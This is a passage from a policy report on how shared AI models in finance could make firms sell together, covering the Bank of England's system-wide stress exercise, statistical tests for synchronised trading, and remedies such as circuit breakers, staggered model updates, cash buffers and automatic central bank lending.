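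The EBA will not collect internal-model data in 2026. It expects most of the banks concerned to move to a standard formula for their capital requirements, and it is still planning the 2027 exercise. Hedge funds have never been part of the exercise, although their own risk limits seem to have driven many of the Treasury sales in March 2020.

### The Bank of England's system-wide scenario

A common-portfolio test shows what a model recommends, but it leaves out the firm's real positions and cash, its staff's decisions, and everyone else's reactions. The Bank of England tried to include all of these in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which it launched in June 2023 and reported on in November 2024.

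About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. They accounted for over 60% of turnover in the gilt market. The scenario was a sudden geopolitical shock lasting ten business days, in which gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points and a hedge fund defaulted. In the first round, firms worked out their losses and margin calls for each day and explained how they would respond. The Bank added up the answers and looked for conflicting plans. In the second round, it worsened conditions in credit and repo markets to reflect the firms' combined actions, and asked whether they would change their plans.

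Pension schemes, insurers, funds and other non-banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls. Variation margin accounted for about 85% of their total need for cash and collateral, and initial margin for about 8%. They met most of this need by pledging securities and sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, whereas pension schemes and liability-driven funds sold about £38 billion in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis. Banks and hedge funds bought roughly what the others sold, so the gilt market kept functioning. But if another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts had been sold, banks would have bought more only at wider trading spreads. About £3 billion of sell orders for sterling corporate bonds found no buyer.

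The most useful finding for detecting synchrony concerned repo. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo borrowing as a way to meet urgent cash needs, but over a third of those managers would have been refused by every participating bank for at least one of their funds. Each plan looked reasonable on its own, and the conflict appeared only when the Bank compared the funds' answers with the banks'.

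The median clearing member also forecast an increase in initial margin nine times as large as the clearing house's own forecast. Many members had assumed that margin would rise as much as in earlier crises, but the clearing houses' models already included those crises, so margin requirements rose by less than 5%.

That difference will shrink as the crises drop out of the data. The Bank warned that many firms rely on recent data in similar ways, so their risk limits could loosen together and then tighten together in the next shock. Supervisors can predict part of this from an inventory of models. If a model has a five-year lookback, for example, September 2022 will drop out of its data in September 2027.

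These results can go out of date quickly. The exercise used firms' positions from October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market. A year later they were net borrowers of about £50 billion, and the Bank estimated that a 10% cut in repo lending to them could cause up to £5 billion of additional gilt sales, more than the total sales in the exercise. Firms also had time to think about their answers, which described what they intended to do.

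Breeden argues that AI makes such multi-round simulations more important. A future exercise could ask firms to run their AI models on the scenario in each round and report the results alongside what their staff would do. If the models recommended selling when staff planned to wait, the Bank would learn how much depended on human approval. The Bank's current exercise involves 46 institutions and covers private equity and private credit. The final report is due in the first half of 2027.

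### Watching a stress as it happens

During a crisis, supervisors need daily data on margin calls, positions and borrowing. In Britain, firms report derivatives under EMIR rules and repos under SFTR rules, while fund managers report on hedge funds under AIFMD rules. The Bank of England now combines these sources, and could use them during the energy shock of spring 2026.

In 2026, before and after the war with Iran began, hedge funds unwound positions that many of them held in common. They sold about twice as many gilts as insurers and pension funds had sold in 2022 before the Bank of England stepped in. The 2022 sales took place within a week, whereas the 2026 sales were spread over a month in which other investors were willing to buy, and the market kept working. The Bank estimated from transaction data that non-banks faced about £0.4 billion of variation margin calls on interest-rate derivatives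 between 27 February and 9 March, compared with about £13 billion in the 2022 episode. Monitoring for synchronised responses should therefore track both total sales and how concentrated they are in time, for example the share that falls on the busiest day.

The next step is to see whether firms move together more than prices and news would predict. For each firm, a supervisor could estimate from past data

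change in position = *a* + *b* × price moves + *g* × news + remainder,

and then compare the remainders across firms. Let *v* be the typical variance of one firm's remainder and *V* the variance of the average remainder of *N* firms. The formula for shared model errors from an earlier section, rearranged, gives the average correlation between firms:

*c* = (*N* × *V*/*v* − 1) / (*N* − 1).

Suppose there are 20 firms and each firm's remainder has a standard deviation of 5% of its position. If the firms acted independently, the average remainder would have a standard deviation of 1.1%. If the supervisor finds 2.5% instead, the average correlation between firms' remainders, *c*, is 0.21.

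This baseline determines when to raise an alarm. If the 20 firms cut their positions by 6% more than expected on one day, that is more than five standard deviations if the firms are independent, but only 2.4 if their remainders usually have a correlation of 0.21. A baseline estimated from quiet years may be too low for a crisis.

Reports under EMIR and SFTR are generally due by the next working day. That is soon enough to detect sales spread over a month, but too late when agents respond to a margin call within half an hour. Each clearing house sees its margin calls as it makes them, but only for its own members.

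Firms may resist more frequent sharing of their positions, but Kohli's index needs only totals. Secure aggregation can produce a total without revealing any firm's trades. Suppose three firms sell 5, 8 and 2 contracts. They agree on secret numbers that add up to zero, such as 40, −15 and −25, and report 45, −7 and −23. The supervisor adds the reports and learns that the firms sold 15 contracts in all. However, the supervisor cannot tell from totals which firms share a model.

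### Shared news or a shared model

Even a high correlation would not show that AI caused firms to sell together, because the trading that measured news doesn't explain can include responses to news the supervisor failed to measure. In spring 2026, hedge funds cut their positions as expectations for interest rates changed. The trades would have looked the same in the data if many of the funds had formed those expectations with the same language model. To separate the effect of a shared model from that of shared news, a supervisor needs a situation in which one changes and the other does not.

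The static-portfolio calculation for March 2020 held firms' positions constant. A supervisor could also hold the model constant. Suppose a firm's risk estimate rises from 100 to 150 in a week in which its supplier also updated the model. If the old version gives 120 on the new data, the market accounts for 20 points of the rise and the update for the other 30. If the firm uses a language model, it could remove one headline from the day's input and rerun the model many times to see whether the recommendation changes. These tests work only if the firm has kept the inputs and can still run the old version.

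Staggered updates can help show how a shared model affects firms' responses. Suppose a supplier updates its model for half of its customers in June and for the rest in July, and markets turn volatile in between. The updated firms cut their positions by 12% and the others by 7%. In a similar episode before the update, the first group had cut by 8% and the second by 6%. The gap has grown from two percentage points to five, so the update probably added three points to the first group's cuts. The evidence would be stronger if the supplier had chosen the order at random. This test doesn't work for SIMM, because its new weights apply to every user on the same day.

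Researchers can compare firms that use a shared model with firms that do not, as long as both receive the same news. But firms choose their models, so the two groups may already differ. Hedge funds with a lot of borrowed money, for example, may be more likely to adopt a fast model, and they would sell more in a crisis anyway. Users' sales can also push non-users into selling, in which case the gap between the groups understates the model's effect on the market.

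When an AI service fails, its users lose the model but still get the news. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and matched them with automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records new trading programs and their trades. On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer traders than usual released new programs, while existing programs kept trading as before. These traders therefore seem to use AI to write their software, but not to make each trade.

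Supervisors of banks and funds would need to distinguish day-to-day use of AI from its use in designing trading rules, since an outage reveals little about a model that shaped a rule months earlier. Some investors do rely on AI from day to day. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao in which trading volume fell markedly during ChatGPT outages, especially in shares of companies with recent news. Lower volume shows that investors depend on the AI, but not that their trades are synchronised. To test for synchrony, supervisors would need to check whether users' trades become less alike during an outage while non-users' trades do not. The comparison with non-users is essential because outages may be more common on busy news days, when many people use the service at once.

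Another approach is to compare firms' risk estimates with what later happened. If firms sold on accurate news, their estimates should match the outcome, and if they shared an error, their estimates should all be wrong in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* uses known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus in this way to test whether AI models' errors pass into people's forecasts. This is harder in markets because selling changes the outcome. If every model overestimates risk and every firm sells, the price falls and the models appear to have been right.

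### The missing data

Most of these designs need information that nobody collects routinely:

| Information | Who has it | Reporting in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives positions and repo | Firms and trade repositories | EMIR and SFTR | Common definitions, and many funds based abroad |
| Hedge funds' risk-taking | Fund managers | AIFMD | A complete picture of their risks |
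| Holders of gilts | Custodians and investors | Partial | The ultimate owners |
| Margin calls on each client | Clearing members | Estimates from transaction data | Calls as clients receive them, including multipliers |
| AI models behind limits, margins and trades | Firms | Occasional surveys | A link between each model and the decisions it feeds |
| Dates of model updates | Suppliers and firms | No routine report | Everything needed to compare early and late adopters |
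| Models' inputs and outputs | Firms | No routine report | Records that would allow a replay |

BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO ran into some of these gaps when they tried to map the links between firms that needed cash in March 2020 and firms that could supply it. The gaps are wider for AI. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. These registers can show that 30 banks buy from the same company, but not whether its model sets their trading limits.

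Supervisors would probably have to collect the rest from the firms because, as Cecchetti and colleagues point out, the main developers of AI are outside supervisors' remit. A firm that uses a model over the internet may not know exactly what the supplier changed or when, so its contract would have to require notice of updates. National supervisors could gather the inventories, and clearing houses could supply margin data. Because many hedge funds trade in several countries, the Financial Stability Board or a similar body would have to agree on common definitions.

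Firms will object to the cost of new reporting. A British taskforce on transaction reporting has already adopted the principles that authorities should collect data only where proportionate and that firms should report the same data only once. A new daily report on AI would be hard to justify under those principles while people still make most decisions. An annual inventory with a dated log of updates would be much cheaper and would still let authorities compare firms that received an update before a shock with those that received it afterwards.

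## Ways to dampen synchronised AI responses

A supervisor who discovered that 40 firms' AI models all sell on the same signal could do little today, because the rules on models and AI apply to each firm separately. Proposed remedies range from slowing each model to central bank loans that start automatically. Circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move, have been used the longest in real markets. Most of the other remedies are untested with AI.

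### Rules that stop at the firm

The main international guidance on AI in finance is the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published for consultation in June. The FSB lists "homogeneous behaviours and correlated outcomes" among AI's risks and warns that common models or data could amplify herding and procyclicality. But its 12 recommended practices are for individual firms. The one on outside suppliers recommends that firms record which AI suppliers they depend on and, for their most important uses, prepare an alternative supplier or a way to do the work by hand. The closest the FSB comes to a collective measure is suggesting that firms explore joint tests with their suppliers.

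The FSB published the final text of its voluntary practices for AI adoption on 15 October, with additions on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). None of the 12 practices DIGIT lists is about firms acting together.

The FSB also wants controls to be proportionate to how much each use of AI matters to the firm. This is sensible for one firm but can miss a risk that builds up across many. If 200 small funds use the same assistant to summarise the news, each can reasonably rate that use as minor, yet all 200 may cut their positions after the same bad summary.

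Rules on model risk also apply to one bank at a time. In 2011 US regulators told banks to consider model risk in aggregate, including reliance on common assumptions or data that could throw off several models at once. This is the monoculture problem, but only among the models inside one bank. Britain's principles for banks, in force since May 2024, require each bank to keep an inventory of its models and have them independently validated.

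Regulators disagree about whether to go further. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter touch for low-risk AI, according to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026). The industry body GFMA (2026) asked the FSB not to make its practices prescriptive. Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* quotes the head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority as saying that "legislation will never keep up" and that more of the regulator's work would be "stewardship". A European Central Bank paper of November 2026 instead called for stronger oversight of critical suppliers and changes to market safeguards, EconoTimes reports.

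The main options break the feedback loop at different points:

| Option | Where it breaks the loop | Who has proposed it | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit on a model's output | Between the risk estimate and the firm's limits | Economists, for margin models | In simulations of margin models |
| Stress data in training | The risk estimate | EU rule-makers, for margin models | By clearing houses |
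| Simple fallback model | The risk estimate | FSB, for continuity at each firm | By individual firms |
| Public-policy aims for AI agents | The decision to sell | Breeden | No |
| Variety of models | Similar estimates across firms | Researchers on monoculture | No |
| Staggered updates | Simultaneous changes in estimates | Common practice in software | Not for shared risk models |
| Extra capital charges | Similar estimates across firms | Cecchetti and colleagues, for imprudent use of AI | No |
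| Supplier oversight | A supplier's failure, which is outside the loop | EU and UK lawmakers | In force |
| Circuit breakers | Between sales and further price falls | Cecchetti and colleagues want more of them | In US shares since 1988 |
| Market-wide stop for faulty AI | Between sales and further price falls | Breeden | No |
| Larger cash buffers | Between the margin call and the sale | Financial Stability Board, Bank of England | By UK liability-driven funds |
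| Automatic central bank lending | Between the margin call and the sale | Danielsson and Uthemann | No |

### Steadying each firm's model

A limit on how fast a model's output may change works like the speed limits on margin described earlier. Without one, the firm in the worked example sells about 26% of its position after the 5% fall in price, almost all of that at once. If the estimate that sets the firm's limits can rise by only 10% a day, the firm sells 9% on the first day, 8% on the second and 5% on the third. No sale moves the price by more than 0.9%, so volatility starts to fall at once, and the firm sells 22% in total.

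In return, the firm spends two days with more risk than its model's recommended level. If the price fell because of real bad news and keeps falling, the firm will lose more than if it had sold immediately. A shared speed limit also makes firms' selling predictable. Traders who see a 5% fall would know that three days of sales were coming and could sell first, as some did ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987. The limit also doesn't help with a margin call, which the firm must meet regardless of its own model's output.

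Training a model on stress data from past crises raises its risk estimates in calm markets, before stress begins. Stress data helped to keep margin increases small in the Bank of England's system-wide exercise. But firms' AI models would all train on the same few crises and might learn to react to the same warning signs. Each firm could also train its model on hypothetical crises of its own, though Cecchetti and colleagues caution that AI predictions about events unlike the past are untested and noisy.

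A simple fallback model gives a firm something to use when its AI fails or produces odd results. In an FSB example, a retail lender runs its old model alongside a new machine-learning one and compares the two. The danger is that many firms will switch to their fallbacks at once. Suppose their AI models react slowly, like the moving average with *d* = 0.99, and the supplier they share goes offline just after the 5% fall. If they all switch to a simple average with *d* = 0.94, their risk estimates jump by 40% without any further news. Firms that were already at their limits would have to sell 29% of their positions. Keeping the last AI estimate for a day or two would avoid the jump, but firms would then be using an outdated number in a crisis.

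Breeden raised the possibility of building public-policy aims into AI agents' objectives. This could make agents account for losses that their firms' sales cause others. If ten firms each own a tenth of a position and one of them sells, the fall in price costs each of them about the same amount. An agent that works only for the seller considers about a tenth of the total loss, and it would sell less, or more slowly, if it considered all of it.

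Cecchetti and colleagues mention, as an ideal, a version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics for finance. The first law forbids a financial AI from harming the financial system, and the second makes it obey people unless that would break the first. An AI that followed these laws literally would refuse a risk manager's order to sell in a crisis. Its firm would then bear the losses if rivals sold anyway, so no firm would want to be the only one using such an AI. A firm's duty to its clients might also prevent it from using one.

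Binding promises may be more practical. In Fu and colleagues' bank-run games, AI depositors caused far fewer bank failures when they could commit to giving notice before withdrawing.

### Making firms less alike

Variety across firms reduces the accuracy of their models, and the earlier formula for the average error gives the loss of accuracy at which variety stops helping. Suppose ten firms all use the best available models, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of their average error is then 0.82 times that of a single model. If a rule moved the firms onto models with a correlation of 0.3, this ratio would fall to 0.37. The new models' typical errors could then be almost 50% larger before the market was worse off. If the rule lowered the correlation only to 0.6, typical errors could be 13% larger.

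The smaller improvement is more likely if firms only vary their suppliers. Ross and colleagues found that language models from different companies were about as alike as models from the same company. Variety would also leave each firm with a worse model for its own purposes. Varying only the models' speed helps little, as the two-firm example showed.

Mixing different kinds of model might dampen synchronised responses. In the fund experiment by Anand and colleagues, Q-learning investors all redeemed together at an investment strength of 0.55, while some copies of a language model redeemed and others stayed. If a fund had 15 investors of each kind and about half of the language-model investors redeemed, 22 of the 30 would leave. Those who stayed would get back 0.88 for every 1 invested, compared with 0.72 for a single investor who stayed while 29 left. This assumes that neither kind would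 behave differently in a mixed fund, which the experiment did not test.

Nobody seems ready to impose variety. The FSB stated that its practices are not meant to influence firms' choice of AI technology.

**Staggered updates** deal with a narrower problem, the shock when a supplier changes a shared model. Suppose a new version raises the risk estimates of ten firms by 20%. If they all update on the same day, they sell 17% of their combined holdings and the price falls by 1.7%, enough to raise their estimates again. If one firm updates each week, each sale lowers the price by less than 0.2%.

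Software companies often release updates in stages for similar reasons. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers and crashed about 8.5 million computers. Breeden cites that case, but she also wants firms to install security fixes quickly, because attackers can study a fix to find the weakness it repairs. Suppliers would therefore have to separate security fixes from changes in how a model estimates risk.

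Firms would also need notice of each update. According to the FSB, some international banks now write this requirement into their contracts, which could let each bank choose when to adopt an update, though banks might still choose the same date.

**Concentration charges** would make it more expensive to use the same supplier as everyone else. As a milder measure, Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that supervisors could demand extra capital from a bank whose use or oversight of AI they consider imprudent. A charge based on suppliers' market shares might not reduce extreme selling, because supplier concentration explained none of the variation in it in Kohli's simulations. Firms could also avoid the charge by buying from a small company that resells the dominant model.

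Supervisors could instead base the capital charge on how closely a firm's responses match the average in a common-portfolio test. But the charge would apply to firms that correctly spotted a danger as well as those that shared a mistake, and a firm could lower its charge by adding random noise to its answers. Bank capital rules also would not cover hedge funds.

Cecchetti and colleagues also propose that AI suppliers share in the losses when things go wrong. A supplier with 500 customers would then have a reason to check what happens if they all follow its model's advice. The law would first have to make clear who is responsible for harm that an AI causes.

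**Supplier oversight** already exists. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), European authorities can designate technology suppliers as critical and inspect them. In Britain, under a regime in force since January 2025, the Treasury designates critical suppliers, and the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority set the standards they must meet. Both regimes aim to keep services running. As Cecchetti and colleagues point out, DORA does not deal with the systemic risks that suppliers create. If a supplier's model led 300 banks to sell on the same morning, the supplier could still meet every resilience standard as long as its service kept running.

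### Circuit breakers and a market-wide stop

A circuit breaker stops trading when a price moves past a set threshold, which gives buyers time to arrive and firms time to find cash. In US shares, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends the day.

The first threshold took effect on four days in March 2020:

| Date | Fall that halted trading | Fall at the close |
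|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 7% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 7% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 7% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 7% | 5.2% |

The market never fell to the 13% threshold, but it closed below the first threshold on three of the four days. The halts did not stop the fall, and nobody knows how far prices would have dropped without them.

A brief trading pause seems to have worked on 6 May 2010. US share-index futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes, partly because automated traders were rapidly passing contracts among themselves. The exchange's system then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Such a pause may work best against AI-driven selling when the programs are reacting mainly to each other and willing buyers are available.

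China had the opposite experience in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main share index, and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within the first 15 minutes, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the system that night, after four days of use.

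The thresholds were so close together that anyone who feared being locked in had only minutes to sell. Something similar had happened in New York on 27 October 1997. The Dow Jones index fell 350 points in about five hours of trading, which triggered a half-hour halt. When trading resumed, the index lost another 200 points in about 25 minutes and hit the next limit.

The earlier example of when selling first pays off can explain this rush. Selling cost the firm $2 and being left behind cost it $20, so it should sell if it saw more than a 10% chance of the others selling. If a halt would trap the firm while bad news accumulated, raising the $20 loss to $40, it should sell at any chance above 5%. AI agents that could calculate how close the market was to the halt threshold might all reach that conclusion at the same moment.

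Cecchetti and colleagues cite a study, based on data from the EU's securities regulator, which found that circuit breakers reduced volatility once they had taken effect. Another study they cite found that volatility rose sharply as prices approached the threshold that triggers a circuit breaker. Cecchetti and colleagues still expect authorities to need more circuit breakers, which cover more markets and act more often, probably with the help of AI. They add that badly designed rules could drive trading abroad.

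More trading halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, price limits on individual US securities halted trading nearly 1,300 times in fewer than 500 shares and funds. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, in part because the halts kept traders from buying the funds while selling the shares.

Circuit breakers halt trading, but they do not remove the margin call that may have caused the selling. A firm that owes cash within the hour and cannot sell its shares will sell something else, which spreads the selling to another market. Circuit breakers also do not cover most trading in government bonds, because investors trade these directly with dealers. The forced sales of March 2020 and September 2022 happened largely in government bond markets.

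In June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presented this as a question for researchers to explore, and the Bank of England has not proposed a rule.

Stopping one firm's faulty program is relatively simple. In August 2012 a software error cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $440 million in about 45 minutes, and a working kill switch would have prevented most of the loss. But when hundreds of firms' models sell together, officials would have to decide within minutes whether the models were wrong or had correctly recognised bad news. Stopping AI trading after real bad news would only delay the fall in prices.

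EU rules require traders to mark orders that come from algorithms, so an exchange could in principle block only those orders. But this could stop buyers as well as sellers. Automated firms supply many of the bids in modern markets, so the remaining human sellers might find nobody to trade with. The block would also miss sales that a person approved on an AI's advice, because they would be treated as human orders.

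### Cash buffers and central bank lending

Larger cash buffers help whether firms act together because of a shared model, a shared mistake or shared news. Since the 2022 gilt crisis, the British funds at its centre have had to prepare for a much larger rise in yields. Cecchetti and colleagues think banks' liquidity requirements may also need to change, because AI could make deposit runs faster.

Buffers are costly to hold, and firms rarely need them. A firm that keeps a reserve of $31 million when it could earn 1% a year more by investing the money elsewhere forgoes $310,000 a year. Firms that compete on returns therefore have a reason to hold only the minimum. If they all do so, a shock slightly larger than the one the rule covers could leave them all short of cash at the same time.

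Central banks can lend to firms that would otherwise have to sell assets, but they have traditionally lent to banks, and many of the forced sellers of 2020 and 2022 were not banks. The Bank of England began to change this in January 2025 with a contingent facility that lends cash against gilts to insurers, pension schemes and liability-driven funds. This interrupts the feedback loop by letting firms borrow against gilts they would otherwise sell. The Bank decides when to open the facility, and hedge funds, which now borrow heavily against gilts, cannot use it.

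Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that such decisions may be too slow when AI systems can start a run within minutes. They propose facilities that open automatically under rules announced in advance. A facility might offer loans against gilts whenever yields rise by more than a set amount in three days.

Announcing a guaranteed loan could be as useful as the money itself, because expecting a loan can hold AI agents back from selling, whereas expecting a trading halt can push them towards it. If the loan limits the firm's loss from waiting to $5 instead of $20, the firm should sell only if the chance of others selling is above 40%, rather than 10%. If the loan limits the loss to $2, selling first has no advantage, so similar AI agents would have no reason to race each other to sell.

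But a reliable central bank loan encourages firms to take more risk. Holding the reserve costs a firm $310,000 a year. Borrowing $31 million from the central bank for two weeks, even at five percentage points above the normal rate, would cost an extra $60,000, and the firm might need to do so once in ten years. A penalty rate alone would therefore not persuade the firm to keep its reserve. The central bank would have to require a minimum reserve or charge a yearly fee for access. To make up the whole difference, the fee would have to be close to 1% of the amount the central bank promised to lend.

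An automatic rule also responds the same way whether prices fall because of forced selling or bad news. In September 2022, part of the fall in gilt prices came from the government's budget, so a central bank lending at the old prices would have lent more than the bonds were worth. It can protect itself by lending less than the current market value, but then firms get the least cash when prices have fallen furthest.

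Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that authorities may use AI to run such lending facilities faster than people can. They would prefer supervisors to develop their own AI systems rather than rely on commercial ones. If a central bank's system came from the same supplier as the borrowers' models, it could make the same errors in assessing a crisis and deny loans just as the firms began to sell.
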